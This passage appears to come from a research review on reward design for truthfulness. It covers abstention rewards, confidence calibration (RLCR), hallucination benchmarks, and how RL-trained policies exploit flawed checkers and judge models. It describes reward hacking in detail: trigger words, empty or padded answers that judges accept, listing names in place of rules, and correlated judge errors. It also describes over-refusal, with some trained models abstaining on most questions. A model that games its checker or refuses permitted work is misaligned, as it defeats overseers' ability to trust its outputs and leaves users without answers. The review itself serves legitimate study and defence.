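| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the reward for saying "I don't know" rose. Wei and colleagues recommend setting this reward to 0 because that gave the best "truthfulness", which they define as right answers minus wrong ones. But this score weights answers the same way as training with a reward of 0 does, so it favours that setting. Raising the reward to +0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6, which might be worthwhile for medical questions but not for trivia.

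### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can instead always answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error.

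If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most, p², by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

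Without the first c, the reward would favour useless answers. An honest model would score −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 at 70%, while one that deliberately gave a wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this calibration-only reward, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

Another common measure of forecasting error, the log score, has a similar flaw even when combined with a reward for correctness. A model that is less than about 65% sure earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by answering honestly. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from five options, a model trained with the log score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. The log score did not cause this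 collapse on ordinary questions, so models do not always learn to exploit a flaw in the reward.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
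|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On other tests, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A developer who hides answers below 75% confidence would therefore find that threshold less reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

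The two research groups disagree about whether it is better to train a model to abstain or to state its confidence. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods if it always answers. Damani and colleagues object that rewarding abstention teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, and that a model that abstains on hard questions may stop learning to solve them. Damani and colleagues' comparison is somewhat unfair to abstention, however, because they told the model trained to abstain never to abstain during the test. The two approaches can also work together, since a developer can use a model's stated confidence to set the threshold for abstaining after training.

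### Leaving out only the doubtful claims

Refusing a whole question is wasteful when the model knows part of the answer. For long answers, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead trains a model to judge each step of its reasoning and keep the doubtful ones out of the answer:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and software labels the step reliable or unreliable.
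3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps.
4. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.
5. For smaller models, a stronger model trained in the same way then corrects the student's own attempts.

If the reasoning about Tomas Ellery, an invented botanist, included a doubtful birth year, the answer could omit the year and still call Ellery a Welsh botanist. The trained model produces the labels itself, so it doesn't need to search when it answers.

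The study scored answers with VeriScore's F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. These are averages over five sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Labelling steps and keeping reliable ones | 69.1 | 71.8 |
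| The same, with correction by a stronger model | 70.6 | – |

Abstention scores low partly because the measure gives any refusal a zero. VeriScore labelled the training data and also measured the results, so some of the gains may come from the model adapting to VeriScore's quirks. The VeriScore and binary rewards gave almost equal results here.

### Refusing too much

A model can avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question, and some training methods make it refuse far too often. In the *TruthRL* study, the imitation method used to teach Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" on factual questions also made it abstain on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

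A checker that rejects correct answers can cause the same problem. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a rule-based checker, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially all the others wrong, probably because fixed rules reject right answers with unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only a share s of the right answers, answering earns 2ps − 1 on average. Once s falls to one half, answering cannot earn more than abstaining, even for a model that is always right.

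Refusal can also spread because it is easier to learn than new facts. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. In one model, wrong answers fell sharply within about 40 training steps, and accuracy rose noticeably only afterwards. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, another model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. The reward favoured refusing here, because the model had been right on only about 4% of the questions it attempted, and answering earns more than refusing on average only when the chance of being right is above 10%.

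The trained model also refused requests for long answers, declining about 30% of biography requests. Because the study counts an answer with no claims as fully correct, these refusals could account for most of the rise in fully correct biographies from 5% to 44%. The accuracy of individual claims is better evidence of improvement, and it rose from 28.7% to 52.2%.

Two measures expose over-refusal. One is the share of all questions, not just attempted ones, that the model answers correctly. The other is how often the trained model refuses questions that the original model reliably got right.

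### Hedging and constant confidence

A model could also avoid penalties by hedging every claim. "Ellery may have been born in 1871" is hard to mark wrong, and a grader might treat it as an abstention. Researchers can compare how often hedged and plain claims are true. If the two are equally accurate, the hedges are uninformative. Researchers could also detect excessive hedging by counting the correct claims an answer states plainly, or by comparing the answer with a list of expected facts.

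Stating the same confidence for every answer is harder to spot, because a model that does this can be perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, which consistently stated 85% to 100% confidence. It looked well calibrated on a test of common sense only because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

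AUROC reveals this because a model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored 0.50, and the RLCR model scored 0.69. A chart of how often the model states each confidence level also makes the problem obvious.

RLCR's reward already discourages constant confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. If it always states 60%, the average of the two, its average reward is 0.6² = 0.36. If it states 90% on the first half and 30% on the rest, its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. The difference equals the variance of the model's chance of being right across questions, so the gain from varying its confidence is small when the questions are about equally hard.

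### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and models answer without search. A judge model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

H = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

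The denominator leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

Artificial Analysis published these figures in late 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October):

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
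| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Wrong answers as a share of all questions equal H × (1 − accuracy), where H is that rate. A model with a lower rate can therefore answer more questions wrongly. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and a rate of 59% would answer about 18% of all questions wrongly, while one with 20% accuracy and a rate of 25% would answer 20% wrongly.

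A model can lower its rate without making fewer errors. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its rate is the number of wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, or 20 / 40 = 50%. If it starts abstaining on 40 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 20 / 80 = 25%, but it still makes 20 errors.

The late-2025 results from Jackson and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy, hallucination rates and overall scores:

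| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate and made the fewest errors, but when it answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. A very low rate does limit total errors, since a model with a rate of 4% can't be wrong on more than 4% of all questions. But a model may also have a low rate because it knows little and refuses to answer nearly every question. In one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

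The firm's overall score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the same trade-off as TruthRL's reward. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models in late 2025, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Accuracy needs to appear beside both the score and the hallucination rate.

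The lowest hallucination rates have fallen quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model ranked first because of its accuracy, while its hallucination rate remained high. An earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis put the lowest rate at 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. OpenAI's models have also improved, but less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%.

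In October, between those two measurements, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores. Removing questions that a model had answered correctly does not change its hallucination rate, because the rate excludes correct answers. The rise from 51% to 59% may therefore be real, although GPT-6 Astra could have missed some of the removed questions.

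## Which checker errors a model learns to exploit

Every reward described so far, including the rewards for abstaining, relies on a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Some mistakes only slow training, while others give the policy an easier way to earn reward than doing the task. Most research on this difference comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare each of the checker's verdicts with a known answer.

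### How random errors weaken the signal

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers a checker accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers it rejects. One number combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts every answer or decides at random. If J is negative, the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

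An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else about the question or the answer. With random errors, a correct answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to J. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves

average advantage = J × (c − a)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of correct answers in the group.

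Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One applies fixed rules to compare final answers, and the other is a judge model. The advantages below assume that 40% of a group's answers are correct and that the errors are random:

| Checker | FPR | FNR | J | Advantage, correct answer | Advantage, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
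| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | +0.54 | −0.36 |
| Judge model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 |

The judge model passes on only half of the signal. But as long as J is positive, training still moves in the right direction on average, so a longer run can make up for much of the lost signal.

Fact-checkers often have a much lower J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy of 55% on single sentences gives a J of about 0.1, and ElementCheck's 65% to 70% gives 0.3 to 0.4. If 90% of the claims in one answer are true and 60% in another, a perfect checker would score them 0.30 apart, while a checker with a J of 0.1 would score them only 0.03 apart on average.

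### How much random error models tolerate

In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. This gave a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were accurate. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, J was 0 and the model learned nothing.

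Other models are less tolerant of checker errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. In another study with a fixed training length, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rate.

Results for Qwen models on this test also need caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model should have gained nothing. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one likely explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. A model like this may score well with very little help from the reward.

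### Errors the policy can trigger

An exploitable error is a false positive that depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can learn to produce, so its rate changes during training. Suppose a checker's only fault is that it accepts any wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and 2% of wrong answers contain it at first. The checker starts with a J of 0.98, better than either real checker in the table. If the policy learns to put the phrase in 95% of its wrong answers, J falls to 0.05.

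Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built errors of this kind. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract long decimals. An exact program checked the results, but in some runs it also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 85.6% with the unaltered checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

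The difference comes from what the models wrote along with each word. "Certainly" usually opened an ordinary step-by-step solution, so the model kept most of its skill and stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward. "Python" led it to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and training reinforced that habit until the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from a perfect checker. They tested many three-token phrases as triggers and found that two things mattered:

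- If a phrase was common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, training collapsed.
- If it tended to accompany right answers, accuracy levelled off too low, even for some phrases that were rare at first.
- If it was rare and tended to accompany wrong answers, it usually died out before the policy could exploit it.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much damage it would do. One altered checker accepted results slightly above or below the right number. Within about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers made it accept near misses on one side only, it started with fewer false positives but did more damage, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

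Even extreme false negatives did less harm. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. Rejecting correct answers can still do harm if the reward offers an easier alternative. With TruthRL's rule-based checker, for example, the model learned to abstain on about 96% of questions.

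Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. A model can learn from a checker that often makes random errors, but even one error that the model can repeatedly trigger may ruin the training.

### Mistakes about one question and mistakes about many

Some systematic checker errors are hard to exploit because they affect only particular questions. If Wikipedia gave the wrong birth year for a botanist, a checker that relied on it would reward that false claim, but repeating the claim wouldn't help the model answer questions about anyone else. A checker that accepts vague praise of any scientist is easier to exploit because it would reward the same tactic thousands of times.

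Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this difference in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplications. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, but the checker always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its false positive rate stayed constant.

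Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different error on each problem, that share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same error on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% and accuracy 84%, though the runs varied widely. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so accepting an error on one problem makes it more likely on the others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. If the checker accepts an error on only one problem, the rejections on the others outweigh that reward.

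Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, one by removing a shared error and the other by removing scattered ones. Removing the shared error left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher when the model took larger training steps. The result comes from a toy model with planted errors, but it is a reason to worry more about a fact-checker's general tendencies, such as accepting trivial claims, than about isolated mistakes in its sources.

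Isolated checker errors can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones the model had produced. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. For factual questions, the equivalent would be a checker that marks as true the same common misconceptions that the model repeats.

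### Judge models that accept empty answers

The most extreme exploitable errors come from some judge models that mark short, generic strings as correct even though the strings contain no attempt at the problem. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted such strings about 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These models are now old, but larger judges were not reliably safer even then.

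Policies learn to exploit these weaknesses during training. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the same empty phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to submit nothing. Two judges with similar accuracy on a normal test set can differ greatly on empty answers, because the test set contains hardly any.

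A model can also exploit a judge by giving it too much content. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks on a simulated phone, with a judge model comparing its messages to the expected ones. On search tasks, the agent began filling its messages with increasingly complex code that contained no answer. The judge couldn't properly assess the code and accepted it.

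### Predicting which weakness a policy finds first

Knowing that a judge accepts an empty answer does not tell a developer whether the policy will ever write one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two questions in a score they call exposure:

exposure = share of the policy's responses that show the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is the number of responses per step, times the fraction that contain the exploit, times the rate at which the exploit passes the judge. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the more common pattern first, even though the judge catches it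 more often.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers:

1. They collected 14 types of content-free answer and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.
2. They planted all 14 types in the policy's fine-tuning examples at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and rotated the rates so that each type had each rate once.
3. They sampled the fine-tuned policy to see how often it produced each type, and recorded the exposure scores.
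4. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only reward, while a hidden program checked the real answers.

The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The policy never learned to exploit a pattern that started with fewer than 1.9 expected rewards per step.

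A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The developers of one judge had trained a second version further for checking mathematics. The second version was more accurate than the original on the policy's answers (98% against 93%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The extra training had made the second version much more likely to accept some of the empty answers.

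Two smaller tests distinguished exposure from the simpler measures that make it up. In six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of those measures gave different predictions, and exposure predicted correctly each time. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might after an audit. Exposure predicted the next exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than the policy's average answer, so using the pattern gave the policy little advantage.

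The score applies only to the first exploit. Once a pattern that passes 60% of the time makes up most of each group, the average reward is about 0.6, and only a pattern that passes more often can become more common. In several runs, a pattern the judge accepted more often then replaced the first. Blocking the first exploit may therefore just lead the model to another.

### Why hard questions are riskier

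All 12 affected runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Nothing happened on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers. The version used here also divides by the spread of the rewards, so in a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, the advantage of an accepted answer is

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

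Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An exploit that passes 60% of the time does three times as well as the average answer on hard problems, but slightly worse than average on easy ones, where training discourages it.

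If the same holds for facts, models are most likely to learn to exploit checker errors on obscure subjects, where they rarely earn reward by answering correctly and already hallucinate most.

Nobody has tested that, and the study has other limits. It used one small model, only mathematics, and weaknesses the researchers already knew about. They planted the patterns because the original policy produced them in just 19 of 174,760 responses, and none of the three runs without planting led to exploitation. The exposure score has therefore yet to predict an exploit that arose naturally. Such exploits do occur, as when policies in the work surveyed by Gupta and Joshi learned on their own to submit empty answers.

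### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Open-ended answers need a different kind of reward. The tests closest to factual writing are in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as mentioning a particular symptom, and a judge model decided which criteria each answer met.

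They compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models checked the results but played no part in the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training: medicine, science | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
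| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |
| Loss of overall quality on a 7-point scale: medicine, science | 2.26, 1.65 | 0.95, 0.31 |

The reward from the weaker judge kept rising long after the panel's scores levelled off. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or discussed the right topic without making the right point. A model can write such answers without having learned the correct one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

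The last row shows that training with even the stronger judge made the answers worse. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it didn't. Completeness improved by about one point on the 7-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

This damage came largely from the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A more accurate judge cannot fix this, because the reward barely counts false statements. The Meta study had much the same problem, where rewarding precision and detail produced better scores and less helpful answers.

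The panel consists of models too, so it may miss some of the same errors as the training judge. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

### An imperfect judge that did no harm

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that some flawed checkers are still usable. They chose a task where a program can grade reasons as well as answers. Rules allow or block a computer request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model explains the decision by citing features, and the program computes exactly which ones mattered. The score combines precision and recall, so citing irrelevant features lowers it.

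The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this exact score and with several degraded versions of it. The model scored 0.73 before training:

| Checker used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Judge model identifies the cited features | 0.87 |
| One rule missing | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.81 and 0.84 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.82 |
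| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.69 |
| Asks only whether the reasons are sufficient | 0.64 and 0.67 |

The last two checkers failed because they did not penalize padding. The policy learned to cite seven or eight features when three were enough, and the checker in the bottom row still gave it 0.94. A fact-checker that counts supported claims without checking whether they are relevant has the same weakness. Checking only the decision failed because almost every answer got the decision right, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

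The random misreadings did more harm than the reversed rewards in the MATH-500 experiment, partly because they accumulate. If a checker misreads each of ten features 15% of the time, it gets at least one wrong in 80% of explanations.

The policy trained with the judge model, by contrast, did as well as the one trained with the exact checker. The judge was slightly too strict on average, but in an audit after training, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time. GRPO learns from comparisons within a group of answers, so a checker can score every answer too high or too low and still work if it ranks them correctly.

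This fits with the rubric study. The harmless judge only had to identify the features an explanation cited, and the scoring formula accounted for precision. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether vague medical statements met a criterion and tended to be too generous, and the rubric did little to discourage false claims. The two results suggest that a mediocre judge may be good enough if the policy can't easily write a worse answer that the checker would score higher. If it can, even an accurate judge may fail, as the Stanford probe did when its policy learned to imitate careful reasoning.

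The evidence for harmless judges is still weak because it comes from a single run with one judge. The damage from padding is better established. It appeared in all ten repeat runs on different software, though it was always smaller than in the original experiment and was not statistically clear in three of the repeat runs.

### How well the defences work

Developers can try to prevent exploitation in several ways, but few of the tests involve factual answers:

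| Defence | Where researchers tested it | Evidence from factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Medical and science rubrics, mathematics | A better claim checker modestly improved biographies |
| Extra conditions | Logic puzzles, phone tasks | Meta's relevance bonus made answers more helpful |
| Limit on drift | Multiplication in a tiny model | Prevented very short answers in one study |
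| Early stopping | Medical and science rubrics | One study used it but did not test it separately |
| Audit before training | Mathematics, explanations of access rules | None |
| Hidden second checker | Logic puzzles, rubrics, arithmetic | Only for measuring final results |

**Stronger judges.** In the rubric study, the stronger judge removed most of the wrongly awarded credit. Elsewhere, accuracy on a fixed set of answers has been a poor guide to how useful a checker is for training. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Robustness to odd answers may matter more than accuracy. One judge in the exposure study accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited that judge.

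Developers can also train a judge to reject known exploits. In one case this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when researchers searched again, they found new strings that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A developer who knows about a loophole can often close it by adding a condition to the checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "it carries a red car". GPT-5 and other models trained on checkable rewards sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that tested only whether each train was classified correctly. The researchers then renamed the trains and applied the model's rule again, which makes a list of names fail without affecting a real rule. Training with the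 original checker taught a model this shortcut, and training with the renaming test prevented it.

Froger and colleagues stopped their agent from exploiting the judge by adding one general check on the style of its messages. Fixed checks also made the judge more reliable. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, only 53% of those that a judge model accepted on its own had succeeded, compared with 99% when a program checked the exact details and order of the actions and the same model judged only the wording. A fact-checker could similarly use a program to compare dates and names, though each fixed check covers only what its author thought of.

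A drift penalty tends to keep accepted answers in their original proportions, including the mix of true and false ones. When Li and colleagues used a strong penalty in the case where each problem had its own accepted error, accuracy fell from 98% to 82% because the penalty stopped training from suppressing those errors. The exposure study used no drift penalty, so it can't show whether one would have prevented the exploits.

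**Early stopping** requires a sign that training has gone wrong, which the reward does not provide. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They sample the policy's answers with the rubric shown, then compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's reward kept climbing.

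The measure is seriously limited as a check on hallucination because it tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric. Under the stronger judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though factual correctness finished lower than it started. A developer would need to monitor false claims separately.

Both the exposure score and the ranking test by Arunkumar and colleagues identified the main danger before training began, and both take little compute. Measuring how often the policy produced each pattern took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in a single run. An equivalent audit for a factual reward could compare a precise answer with a padded version, a relevant answer with one that drifts off topic, and a specific claim with a vague one, then count how often the checker scores the worse one higher. It would also have to measure how often the policy writes the worse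 kind. An audit can only test for weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and the policy's behavior changes once training starts.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors a checker accepts. Detecting them requires separate information about which answers are correct. The paper proposes a correction that uses audits of part of the output to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. It did both in the paper's experiments, but it works only if the correction is stronger than the pressure from the faulty reward.

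Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler version, using an exact checker for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to fix runs that would otherwise have levelled off too low. Runs that would have collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the policy still used the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

If a second checker also supplies reward, the policy may learn to exploit it too. A checker used only for monitoring avoids this, but it helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. People are the obvious choice for checking small samples. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 answers at each of ten points in a training run would cost about $4,000. A sample of 100 estimates the share of answers with a serious error to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect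 a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline.

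## Shared mistakes and the measurement of progress

A second checker catches what the first one misses only if the two miss different things. Suppose three judge models each miss 20% of false claims, and a developer rejects any claim that at least one of them flags. The share that gets past all three depends on how much their misses overlap:

| Overlap between the judges | False claims that all three miss |
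|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| Half of each judge's misses are claims that fool all three | about 10.1% |
| Their misses are identical | 20% |

In the middle row, 10% of false claims get past every judge, and each judge independently misses a ninth of the rest. Adding more judges of the same kind could not bring the share of false claims that they all miss below 10%. Extra judges also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 10% of true claims, three independent judges together flag 27% of them.

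### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

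Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which could explain part of this agreement. Even so, a checker that chooses the same wrong option as the model it is checking can't catch the error. Models from the same company agreed on more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Accuracy complicates such comparisons because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard correction is

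similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such models that match on 91% of questions would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability a model gives each option. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

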